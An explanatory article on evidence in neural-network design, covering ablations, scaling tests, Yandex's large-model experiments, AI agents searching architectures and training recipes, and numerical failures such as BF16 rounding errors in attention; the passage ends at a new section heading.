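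To produce a scaling curve, practitioners repeat the comparison at several model sizes and extrapolate the trend to larger ones. Unlike a test at one size, this can reveal whether a gain grows or shrinks with size. But if one design is tuned less well as the models grow, the curve will wrongly show it falling behind. Such a tuning problem may be why Muon's speedup shrank with size in tests by Wen and colleagues but not in tests by Qiu and colleagues.

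Hardware requirements are the easiest reason to check. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. By Hugging Face's formula, a model the size of Llama 3 8B would need about 4 gigabytes of memory for 8,192 tokens if each of its 32 heads had its own keys and values, and about 1 gigabyte if groups of four heads shared them. This calculation requires no training, but it doesn't measure quality, so the ablation was still needed for SmolLM3.

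Finally, developers may reject a promising design because they fear it will ruin the training run. SmolLM3's main run took 276,480 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Suppose a change would save 2% of that, about 5,500 hours, but had a 3% chance of ruining the whole run. The expected loss would be about 8,300 hours, so the change would not be worth making. In practice, nobody knows the probability of failure. Teams that avoid a risky design never find out whether it would have failed, so their decision can be reasonable but is not evidence against the design.

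### Preparing a run that is too costly to repeat

Google Research's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), by Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, was an early attempt to write down how experts combine these kinds of evidence. It described "an astonishing amount of toil and guesswork" in getting networks to work, and noted that people rarely documented the recipes they used. It acknowledged that the best recipe was unknown and invited readers to propose alternatives, with evidence. According to the course notes *A Playbook for Tuning Deep Learning Models*, it advised starting a new project with an established architecture that works well on similar tasks, and leaving any custom design until that baseline is reliable.

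Hugging Face's guide applies the same approach to large language models. The team starts with a proven recipe for a model close to the size and type it wants, because that recipe already includes years of other people's fixes. It then changes one thing at a time. It keeps a change only if tests show better performance or another benefit, such as lower memory use, without unacceptable harm. The improved recipe becomes the baseline for the next test. Hugging Face advises testing even software updates and two-line edits this way, because either can change the results.

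Testing one change at a time shows which change caused a difference, but the outcome can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 3.00. Change A alone lowers it to 2.99, change B alone raises it to 3.01, and both together lower it to 2.97. A team that tests A first will keep it, then find that B helps too. A team that tests B first will reject it and, unless it returns to B later, end up at 2.99. Hugging Face suggests removing the accepted changes one by one at the end if there is enough compute. This can reveal an accepted change that no longer helps, but it doesn't retest changes the team rejected earlier.

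The tests have to be small enough to repeat. Most of Hugging Face's architecture tests trained a model with 1 billion weights on 45 billion tokens. Each of these took eight GPUs about a day and a half, or around 300 GPU-hours, which is 0.1% of what the main run used. Running every test on the full Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, would have taken too much compute, so Moonshot AI ran some on a model with 3 billion.

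Small tests can still use a lot of compute in total. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, which together with debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, 58% as much as the main run. Even so, the team had to restart the main run after 1 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem at scale.

The team must then decide which results from small models to trust. Hugging Face says that a change that harms a small model can be confidently ruled out for a large one, while a change that helps needs a longer test. The advice to test helpful changes for longer is well supported. Ruling out harmful changes saves compute but is riskier, because Tay and colleagues found that the best architecture changes with model size.

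### A gain that disappeared in a longer run

Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Meets Mamba*, illustrate why a promising result needs a longer test. They trained a Mamba-2 model with 130 million weights. Mamba-2 carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention, and each of its blocks has two large matrices, one for input and one for output. After 1 billion tokens, the loss was 3.418 with AdamW throughout, 3.347 with Muon on both matrices, and 3.302 with Muon on the output matrix alone.

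The input matrix consists of five parts with different functions, so they tried using Muon on some of these parts as well as on the output matrix. In pilot runs of 200 million tokens, one combination of three parts lowered the loss by a further 0.0076. When they repeated the comparison with 2.6 billion tokens and four seeds, the same combination raised the loss by 0.0065.

Battalov and colleagues blame the small scale of the pilot, but the longer runs also used a different collection of text. The combination was the best of the four they had tried, so its pilot result may have been partly luck. A longer run on the original text would help distinguish between these explanations.

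Muon's main advantage, on the output matrix, was more persistent. On the second text collection, its lead over AdamW in loss shrank from 0.083 after 1 billion tokens to 0.043 after 2.6 billion. In a single pair of runs with 50 billion tokens, the lead was 0.017, and average accuracy on seven tasks was 42.0% with Muon and 41.7% with AdamW. A practitioner relying on the short runs would have correctly picked the optimiser with the lower loss, but greatly overestimated how much the choice would matter.

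### Yandex's four large tests

Yandex ran much larger tests for the model it describes in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, which has 80 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them per token. The team started with Yandex's earlier training data and the architecture of an existing model, Qwen3-Next. It then changed the data, the architecture and the hyperparameters in turn, keeping the earlier changes each time. It trained each of the four versions from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The total, 8 trillion tokens, is almost half of the 17.5 trillion used in the final model's general training.

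These are the average scores in percent:

| Version | Factual knowledge | Mathematics | Programming | MMLU-Pro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 | 53.4 | 63.0 |
| New data | 60.1 | 72.8 | 79.2 | 55.8 | 67.0 |
| New data and architecture | 61.4 | 72.1 | 82.0 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| New data, architecture and hyperparameters | 62.3 | 75.4 | 80.7 | 58.1 | 69.1 |

The new data produced almost two-thirds of the total gain and raised the score on all 13 tests. The new architecture added 1.7 points and the new hyperparameters added 0.5. Yandex ran each version only once, so the 0.5-point gain is uncertain. If the average score varied between seeds as much as it did for Zhao and colleagues' much smaller baseline, it would be less than two standard deviations of the difference between two runs.

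The order of the changes also affects how much credit each one gets. Mathematics scores fell slightly with the new architecture, then rose by 3.3 points with the new hyperparameters. The old hyperparameters may have suited the new architecture badly, in which case part of the gain credited to tuning is due to the architecture.

To support its choice of Muon, Yandex cites an earlier comparison with AdamW that found a larger saving than most later comparisons have. For the architecture, the team ran its own ablations on models with 5 to 15 billion weights. These included Attention Residuals and Kimi Delta Attention, which also carries a running summary but controls more finely what it forgets. Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 compared with the mechanism in Qwen3-Next.

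### Choosing a loss that predicts performance

Yandex used scaling curves to choose the learning rate and batch size. The team trained models with about 5 and 10 billion weights on 100 to 600 billion tokens, found the settings with the lowest loss for each model size and token count, and extrapolated to the full model. At first, it measured loss in the usual way, on documents held back from the training data.

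The team then tested a prediction with two runs of 2 trillion tokens. One used the predicted batch size of 16 million tokens, and the other used half that, with a lower learning rate to match. If the prediction was right, the smaller batch should not have helped, but it raised the average score from 63.98% to 64.44%, with significant improvements on ten of 59 benchmarks and a significant decline on one. At the 5% threshold that Yandex used, about three of the 59 would have changed significantly by chance, so the result is unlikely to be just noise.

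To find out what had gone wrong, the team ranked its models by loss on different kinds of text and compared each ranking with the ranking by benchmark score:

| Text used to measure the loss | Agreement with the benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web pages | 87% |
| Benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

If these figures are the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, the usual method did slightly worse than chance. The high figures are probably inflated, because Yandex chose the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks, and loss on benchmark data should be expected to predict benchmark scores. A fairer test would apply the chosen texts to a new set of models.

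The choice of validation text had a large effect on the settings. For a batch of 33 million tokens, the original validation set gave a best learning rate of 0.00051. Averaging the predictions from several of the better sets gave 0.00082, with a standard deviation of 0.00021, and Yandex used this average. A formula published by another developer, roughly adjusted for its different learning-rate schedule, gave 0.00032. All three predictions came from scaling curves, yet the highest is more than two and a half times the lowest.

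### A failure the smaller models did not show

A preliminary run of the large model failed at the learning rate that the team's scaling curves predicted. The outputs of the model's expert layers grew rapidly, and then the loss jumped. None of the smaller models had done this, and the team first suspected that the learning rate was too high.

Repeated tests on the full model would have been very expensive, so the team looked for a smaller model that failed in the same way. They removed some layers but kept the full width of each layer and the number of experts per token. The failure reappeared, so it did not require the network's full depth. It had not appeared in the ordinary small models, perhaps because they were too narrow.

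The team could now try many fixes cheaply:

| Fix | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large scores in the router, which selects the experts | Still unstable | Rejected |
| A different way of balancing work among experts | Still unstable, but better benchmark scores | Kept for the scores |
| SwiGLU with extreme values cut off | Lower benchmark scores | Rejected |
| Normalisation with an added gate | Smaller values, but extreme ones remained | Rejected |
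| The same normalisation, with GLU instead of SwiGLU | Stable, but lower benchmark scores | Rejected |
| The same normalisation, with Attention Residuals | Stable with no loss of performance, but about 5% slower | Rejected |
| Penalty on large outputs of the expert layers | Stable, with no loss of performance or slowdown of that kind | Adopted |

The 5% slowdown was a serious drawback because, over 17.5 trillion tokens, it would have added about as much training time as another 0.9 trillion tokens. The SwiGLU result also suggests that a method that works in one model may not work in another, since clipping had successfully controlled extreme values in Step 3.5 Flash. Yandex points out that its version of clipping sets the gradient to zero for values beyond the limit, so those values don't contribute to updating the weights that produced them.

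The penalty that Yandex adopted adds a term to the loss. For each token, it takes the outputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ of an expert layer and computes

(log(eˣ¹ + eˣ² + … + eˣⁿ))².

The logarithm is close to the largest output when one output is much larger than the rest. The penalty is about 1.9 for the outputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and about 100 for (10, 0, 0, 0). Almost all of the penalty's gradient in the second case is on the 10, so the penalty pushes that value down and barely affects the others. The penalty is only about 1.2 for (−10, 0, 0, 0), so it does not directly limit large negative outputs. Yandex averages the penalty over tokens and layers and multiplies it by a constant before adding it to the loss.

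With this change, the final model trained stably at the predicted learning rate. The team had first suspected the learning rate, and lowering it might also have prevented the failure, but that would have meant giving up the value their experiments supported.

Yandex had a similar disappointment with its training data. Adding rewritten versions of factual texts had raised the score on a test of factual knowledge by about 6 points in a short run. In longer runs with a much larger collection of text, the expected gains did not appear, and some runs scored lower than the shorter ones. The team attributes this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the training data. It then rewrote many more documents, and the score rose by about 5 points in a later long run that combined all its data improvements.

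## Leaving the choice to search programs and AI agents

Yandex's engineers decided themselves which fixes and settings to try. Researchers can also leave that decision to a program. Earlier programs chose among options people had defined, but since 2025 language models have also been inventing the options.

### How a search program works

A search needs a space of possible designs, a way to propose candidates, a quick estimate of how good each one is, and a rule for which to keep. In the search that found the activation function Swish, for example, the candidates were formulas, and the estimate was the accuracy of a small classifier that used the formula.

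The estimate can come from a short training run, with longer runs for promising designs. Suppose there are 64 designs and a full run takes 64 hours, so training them all would take 4,096 hours. A program could train each for one hour, the best 16 for four hours, the best four for 16 hours and the last one for 64. Each round takes 64 hours, or 256 in total. But the program will discard a design that starts slowly, even if it would have been the best after a full run.

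Searching for architectures in this way is called neural architecture search. In 2016, Zoph and Le trained a network to write descriptions of image classifiers and learn from the classifiers' accuracy, which required training 12,800 of them. Later methods saved computation by training one large network that contained all the candidates and using its weights for each one.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether sophisticated methods of proposing designs beat random choice. On one image task and one text task, picking designs at random and stopping the weak ones early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method. Random search with shared weights did even better. These results suggest that much of the success of architecture search comes from people defining a search space that leaves out bad designs.

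In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched a much less restricted space and found Lion. They started an evolutionary search from AdamW, written as a short program. The search repeatedly compared a few programs, copied the best, changed the copy slightly and discarded the oldest program in the pool. Testing a program meant using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip. A search generated 200,000–300,000 programs but had to test only about a tenth of them, because many were invalid or equivalent to earlier ones.

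In some searches, scores on the small tasks kept rising after performance on larger tasks had started to fall. The researchers therefore tested the highest-scoring programs on progressively larger tasks, then simplified the best one by hand. The result, Lion, beat AdamW in their image experiments but did not reliably beat it in the later benchmarks on language models.

### Agents that design architectures

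Language models can write a new design as code, so nobody has to define the space in advance. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built a system called ASI-Arch that proposes designs, trains them and uses the results to propose more. It started from DeltaNet, which replaces attention with a running summary, as Mamba-2 does. The candidates went through three stages:

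| Stage | Designs trained | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion |
| First check | About 150 | 340 million | 1 billion |
| Final check | 5 | 1.3 billion | 15 billion |

In the first check, 105 designs beat the existing ones. In the final check, the best design averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet. But its lead was 1.5 points on the eight tests that had guided the search and only 0.25 on the six new ones. The lead could have shrunk because the search partly selected for luck on the first eight tests, although the new tests may also be less sensitive.

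The averages are noisy too. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed successor to DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points below it, mostly because of a 6.6-point gap on a single test. The five finalists also processed 18–32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet during training. They trained on the same number of tokens as DeltaNet, so part of their advantage may come from extra computation.

Some of the ideas also worked in other architectures. Xu and colleagues had the system turn its findings into design rules and apply them to 340-million-weight models from three other families. The selected variants beat their baselines by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points.

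In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tested far fewer designs and gave each the same amount of computation, so slower designs were trained on less text. They used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each briefed in a different field, such as Bayesian filtering. In 80 attempts, the agents produced 63 designs that trained successfully at 150 million weights. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, supplements the matrix that Gated DeltaNet-2 uses as its memory with a separate vector. This vector supplies the same context to every query, and the network updates it before the matrix.

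The design's advantage in retrieving facts from a text was far larger in the quick test that guided the search than in any later test:

| Retrieval test | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test used in the search, 150 million weights | 28.9% | 50.0% |
| Full test, 150 million | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| Full test, 1.3 billion | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Realistic tasks not used in the search, 1.3 billion | 32.5% | 33.4% |

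The quick test checked whether the model could predict the right continuation, while the full test required it to generate an answer. At 1.3 billion weights, the new design also had lower perplexity and scored 1.9 points higher on common-sense questions. The improvement seems to have carried over to the larger model, but it was much smaller than the search result suggested.

The agents' choice of design also depended on what the search rewarded. When Liu and colleagues ran a second search that rewarded only language modelling, the winning design had a lower perplexity on LAMBADA than Context-First DeltaNet (46.4 against 52.3), but was worse at retrieval and common-sense questions.

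### Agents and the NanoGPT speed record

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop to improve programs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites it for speeding up low-level GPU code. This makes existing designs run faster but doesn't produce new ones. For agents that change the training recipe, the best public record is the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon first appeared. Contestants train a language model with 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as they can.

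In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), an early test of this ability, agents struggled to reproduce past records even when given a detailed description of the changes. By April 2026, METR had counted 77 records, which together cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four were credited jointly to people and AI agents. METR rated the ideas behind those four as shallow or moderate, but did not find them clearly different from recent human ideas. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts preceded them.

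The company Prime Intellect reported its agents' failures as well as their successes in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Two agents worked on a version of the contest that fixes the data and architecture and counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs, with around 100 human interventions, and lowered the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. They mostly combined and tuned published methods, and neither improved on the baseline when the rules required new ideas. They also sometimes tested a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have rejected good methods. Removing components one at a time cut about 20 steps from one agent's recipe, because some components were slowing training.

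Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment that followed in August, with 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, while the human record was 2,600. Most models found similar ideas, none fundamentally new, but the better models ran better experiments, repeating borderline results with more seeds and retesting old failures after the recipe changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together, which testing one change at a time would miss.

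These gains may not extend to larger models. Prime Intellect tested the methods only on models with 124 million weights and does not strongly expect them to scale.

### Agents compared with experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. They set eight open-ended research tasks, including pretraining language models and selecting training data. The model or human expert described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model counts as twice as efficient.

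Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, which came from 24 recruited experts. The 95% range was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied between tasks. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

The strongest experts still handled noise better than Claude Fable 5.1. They first measured how much results varied between runs, then ignored single-run gains smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. But in the speedrun, agents measured the noise themselves in 62 of about 100 agent runs. The rules gave them an estimate of the noise and required repeated runs, so agents may take more care when the task makes the problem obvious.

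The tasks also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but it matters for real design work, where someone has to choose the measure and may choose badly. For example, Yandex's first choice of validation text led to the wrong batch size.

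OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured agents on the company's own research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), these were the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

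OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An unusual component often needs new code to run in the finished model, as Kimi K3's activation function did. Agents may therefore find new designs faster than they can make them practical.

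### What a winning design proves

Automated search can make comparisons fairer, because a program can put every candidate through the same protocol. It also makes it easy to run many trials, and as with repeated significance tests, each extra trial is another chance for a lucky result. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported that agents set up by the researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days.

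Suppose every candidate is exactly as good as the baseline, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0082, as it did in the 300-million-weight model discussed earlier. The best of 63 candidates will then appear to beat the average by about 0.019, and the best of 1,773 by about 0.028. Both differences are similar in size to the improvement from Attention Residuals.

Now suppose the candidates' true quality varies as much as the noise does. The best of 63 candidates will appear 0.027 better than average but really be about 0.014 better, and the best of 1,773 will appear 0.039 better but really be about 0.020 better. The larger search finds a better design, but in both cases half of the winner's apparent lead is luck. Retraining the winner with new seeds would reveal this and take little extra compute.

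The agent searches used different safeguards:

| Search | Larger model | Tasks kept out of the search | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | 1.3 billion weights, up from 20 million | Six benchmarks | One result per finalist |
| Context-First DeltaNet | 1.3 billion, up from 150 million | Realistic retrieval tasks | One result per model |
| Prime Intellect, August | None | None | Eight fixed seeds per record |

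Running the winning design on a larger model also introduces new randomness, so it partly replaces a rerun with new seeds. However, one run per design cannot separate a small gain from noise. Prime Intellect's rule is stricter about noise, requiring the average loss over eight runs to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A recipe would meet this threshold by luck about once in a thousand attempts. But the seeds were the same every time, so an agent could gradually fit its recipe to them. Testing the final recipe on new seeds after the search would rule this out. TasteVal reduces a similar risk by showing the model only validation scores and grading its final submission on hidden test data.

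A search also changes how designers can justify a choice. The evolutionary search selected Lion's update rule for its score, and people had to look for an explanation afterwards. Language models can give reasons when they propose a design. Liu and colleagues required each proposal to state why the change should help and what result would count against it. This is better than inventing a reason once the result is known, but it does not remove the effect of selection. If 63 designs are each proposed with a plausible reason and one wins by luck, its reason will look confirmed.

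An agent can separately test its reason for a choice, as Kimi K3 did in one speedrun attempt. Muon's standard iteration brings singular values only roughly to 1, so the agent calculated coefficients that brought them much closer. If Muon worked because of accurate orthogonalisation, this should have improved training. Instead, the loss was 0.002 higher. That difference could be noise, but the result did not support this explanation, and the agent revised its hypothesis.

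Agents also keep records that human researchers rarely publish. Prime Intellect released the logs of its roughly 10,000 runs, including the failures. Readers can see how many designs failed before one succeeded, which they need to know to judge whether its success was luck.

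## What poorly understood design choices do to reliability

A design can get the best score and still fail in ways the score did not measure, whether a person or an agent proposed it. This was part of Rahimi's worry in the 2017 talk that compared machine learning to alchemy, where Rahimi said that people were building systems that "govern healthcare and mediate our civic dialogue" (quoted in Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, 2017). Such failures are easiest to study in training runs, because researchers can repeat a run and change one thing at a time.

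### Batch statistics from the wrong weights

Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track of the first AlgoPerf competition even though it did not work properly with batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer stores running averages during training because the finished network may have to process a single example, with no batch to take a mean from. The original entry collected these averages using the training weights, y, but applied them to a different set of weights, x, when the network was tested.

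Suppose a unit's values average 12 at y and 10 at x, with a standard deviation of 2 at both. In training, the layer subtracts each batch's own mean, so the normalised values average zero. In testing, it subtracts the stored mean of 12 from values that average 10 and divides by 2, so the normalised values average −1. If the values are normally distributed and ReLU comes next, the unit is active for 16% of examples instead of 50%, and its average output falls by about 79%. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. The problem doesn't show up in the training loss, which is computed without the stored averages.

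On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the original entry's validation accuracy stalled and fluctuated. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe a revised version that no longer updates the stored averages at y. Instead, it runs an extra forward pass at x on every third step to collect them. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, this adds about 11% to the computation.

The revised version trained stably on ResNet-50, where the fault had ruined the results. It still missed the target, but so did every other entry. The fault did little harm on DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that also uses batch normalisation. The faulty version reached the target there in 73% of the time allowed, and the revised version took 76%.

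The revision also changed how the optimiser applies weight decay and how it averages the weights. In one of the two software frameworks, the original version reached the translation target in 67% of the time allowed, but the revised version did not reach it. The translation network is a Transformer, and Transformers rarely use batch normalisation, so the cause was probably one of the other changes or chance.

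### Rounding errors that build up

One of the examples in Rahimi's talk was a network that stopped working after someone changed how the software rounded numbers. *An Addendum to Alchemy* later explained that the new rounding had changed Adam's β₂ from 0.999 to 1. Adam's average of squared gradients then stays at its starting value of zero, and the correction for that starting value divides by 1 − β₂ᵗ, which is also zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was a software bug and not a weakness of the algorithm. They stood by two other examples, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different solutions.

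The order matters because computers round after each addition. Many large models train in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight binary digits of each number. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. If a program adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right, each 257 rounds back to 256, so the total is 256. If it adds the two ones first, the total is 258.

Such errors usually cancel out, but not always. For more than two years, people reported that the loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps when they trained GPT-2 in BF16 with FlashAttention, a program that computes attention in blocks to save memory. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, replayed the same batches in the same order and changed one part of the calculation at a time. Training still failed when only the second layer used FlashAttention. Replacing FlashAttention in that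 layer alone prevented the failure, as did computing the output of attention in 32-bit numbers.

They found that the rounding errors tended to have the same sign and to push the weights in a similar direction at every step. Ten thousand errors of 0.001 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.1 if their signs are random. A small change that removed most of this bias made training stable.

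In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that was much harder to notice than an exploding loss. They trained a Transformer with 450 million weights on 50 billion tokens, using FlashAttention-3. Training looked normal for the first 25 billion tokens. The gradient then grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 higher (a 22% higher perplexity) than in an otherwise identical run with 32-bit attention. The software never reported an error or produced an invalid number.

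To find the cause, they froze the model after 33.6 billion tokens and recalculated the attention gradients in two of its 24 layers using 32-bit numbers. This removed almost all of the excess gradient. Part of the error came from a rounding problem that developers already knew about but thought mattered only for extreme inputs. FlashAttention-2 had a fix that was off by default, and FlashAttention-3 did not include it.

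With a similar repair, the run stayed stable to the end, but the gradients were still wrong. In the affected layers, the typical error in a query's gradient was 2.19 times as large as the gradient. That gradient is a weighted sum of the keys. The weights should add up to zero, so that anything the keys have in common cancels out, but rounding can make their sum nonzero. In one example, four keys all have 65,536 as their first number, and the weights are 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0. BF16 rounds the first weight to 1, so the weights add up to −0.0029. After scaling by 1/8, the first number of the gradient is −24 instead of 0.

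Their own method makes the weights add up to zero again after rounding. It reduced the typical error to 0.34% and made each step take 4.7% longer. The model reached the same loss as with 32-bit attention.

These results also raise the question of whether designs such as QK-Norm, which developers use to stop attention scores from growing too large, sometimes leave the cause of the growth in place. In the repaired run, typical scores in the two affected layers reached 40,000–50,000, compared with less than 10 when the gradients were accurate. Wrong gradients caused this growth, so a design change that limited the scores would not have fixed the underlying problem. One model of this size is not enough to tell how often the same is true of larger models.

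### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even when training goes well, the loss may not determine how a network behaves on new inputs. Suppose a linear network has two inputs that are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is twice either one. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give perfect answers. But if the second input later breaks and reads 0 while the first is 3, the three networks output 6, 3 and 0. The starting weights decide which solution plain gradient descent finds. Both weights receive the same gradient because their inputs are equal, so starting from (0, 0) leads to (1, 1), while starting from (1, −1) leads to (2, 0).

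In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification and showed that it affects real networks. They trained models that differed only in their random seed. The models scored nearly the same on ordinary test data but differed more on harder tests, such as detecting eye disease in pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. In 2023, Hong Liu and colleagues found that small language models with the same pretraining loss also performed differently on later tasks, depending on their size, the training algorithm and how long training continued after the loss had levelled off.

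The choice of optimiser may have such an effect too. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained image classifiers and language models on clean data, then tested them on blurred or noisy pictures and on text with typing errors. These are the average results:

| Network | Measure | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11 million weights | Accuracy | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
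| ViT-S, an image Transformer, 22 million | Accuracy | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Perplexity | – | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 354 million | Perplexity | – | 33.6 | 31.9 |

Muon did best in all four cases. Its lead over SGD (gradient descent on batches of examples) was small on ResNet-18, but its leads on ViT-S and GPT-2 were much larger than the variation between three seeds. GPT-2 Medium had only one run per optimiser. The order of the other two depended on the architecture, with SGD ahead of Adam on ResNet-18 but well behind it on ViT-S.

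It is less clear that Muon itself makes networks more robust. Ruan and colleagues gave each optimiser the same training budget and tuned its learning rate, but they did not compare models with the same loss on clean data, so Muon's models may simply have been better overall. On GPT-2, the gap in perplexity is equivalent to a difference in loss of about 0.05, which is about as large as Muon's lead on ordinary text in the Mamba-2 experiments described earlier. Comparing models saved when they reached the same clean loss would separate the two explanations. Ruan and colleagues did prove that Muon separates the classes by a wider margin than Adam at equal training loss, but only for a simplified one-layer classifier.

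They also measured how varied the networks' internal features were. Their measure, the effective rank, is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 4 if it is spread equally over four. ViT-S networks trained with Muon had an average effective rank of 6.9, compared with 1.9 for Adam. Muon's average was 44% higher than Adam's on GPT-2 but only 5% higher on GPT-2 Medium, so the effect may be much weaker in large language models.

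The pretrained networks were also tested on new tasks, and those trained with Muon did at least slightly better on all of them. Some of the differences were well within the noise. For example, after fine-tuning on one set of instructions, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45.8 with Muon and 51.9 with Adam, with standard deviations of 5.6 and 6.9.

### A solution that did not last

A network can also learn a good solution and then lose it. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) studied this in single-block Transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. On tasks like this, a network often memorises its training examples and learns to handle new ones only much later, which researchers call grokking.

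In Janati and colleagues' main comparison, networks trained with Muon learned to handle new pairs after a median of 5,400 steps, compared with 8,300 for those trained with AdamW. Speed alone would favour Muon. But in an earlier search, networks trained with each of the nine Muon settings later lost accuracy on new pairs, as did those trained with four of the seven AdamW settings that had learned the task. The main comparison favoured AdamW on stability, because it used AdamW's most stable setting but Muon's fastest, as none of Muon's settings was stable.

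They then examined five failures by combining parts of the network from just before and just after the failing step. The old final layer worked with the new features, but the new final layer failed with the old ones. In one run, the old final layer classified 100% of unseen pairs correctly and the new one 0.93%, about as good as guessing. A newly trained final layer could recover at least 98% accuracy, so the features still contained the information needed to classify the pairs.

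AdamW made the damaging update, since Muon updates only the hidden matrices in these networks. Muon also contributed, because freezing the hidden matrices in one run prevented the failure for the 2,000 steps tested.

Rounding was again part of the cause. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99999999, the gradient should push that answer up by 0.00000001 and push the others down by the same total. In 32-bit numbers, the probability rounds to 1, so the upward push disappears and the gradients no longer add up to zero. An equal error for every answer would not change the network's choice, but Adam scales each weight's step separately and can turn an equal error into unequal changes. By then the features' average was also over 10,000 in length, which magnified the effect of small changes in the final layer.

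Calculating the loss more accurately prevented the collapse. None of five networks failed by step 100,000, whereas all five did with the standard calculation. All five also failed when Janati and colleagues instead cut Muon's learning rate to a tenth, the more obvious remedy. When they added RMS normalisation to the architecture, all four new runs failed despite the more accurate calculation, this time because of updates to the embeddings.

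### Predicting when a design will stop working

Without a tested explanation, designers have to assume that what worked before will work again. AlgoPerf shows that this is risky even between similar tasks. Two of its networks learn speech recognition from the same recordings, but the learning rates that worked best with NAdamW hardly overlapped. For AdEMAMix, the best rates for reconstructing medical scans did not overlap with those for two other tasks. These ranges are rough because they come from the best five of 100 settings. Larger models can also behave unexpectedly, as with HybridNorm's divergence at 3 billion weights and the instability in Yandex's full-width model.

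A good explanation can turn such a surprise into something measurable. For a case with two keys, Chen and colleagues calculated that the rounding error, relative to the true gradient, can be as large as

2 × 2⁻⁸ × (length of the average key) / (distance between the keys).

If the average key is 10 times as long as the distance between the keys, the error can reach 8% of the gradient. At 128 times, the error can be as large as the gradient. The formula gives engineers a ratio to monitor during training. Earlier tests probably missed the problem because developers usually check attention code on random inputs, whose keys have little in common, whereas the keys in some layers become very large late in training.

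An explanation can pass a good test and still be incomplete. Qiu and Yao traced the GPT-2 failure to errors in the output of attention and confirmed this by removing those errors. Chen and colleagues also stabilised training by repairing that output. The repair looked sufficient because training was stable, but a large error remained in a later part of the calculation.

### How far testing can replace explanation

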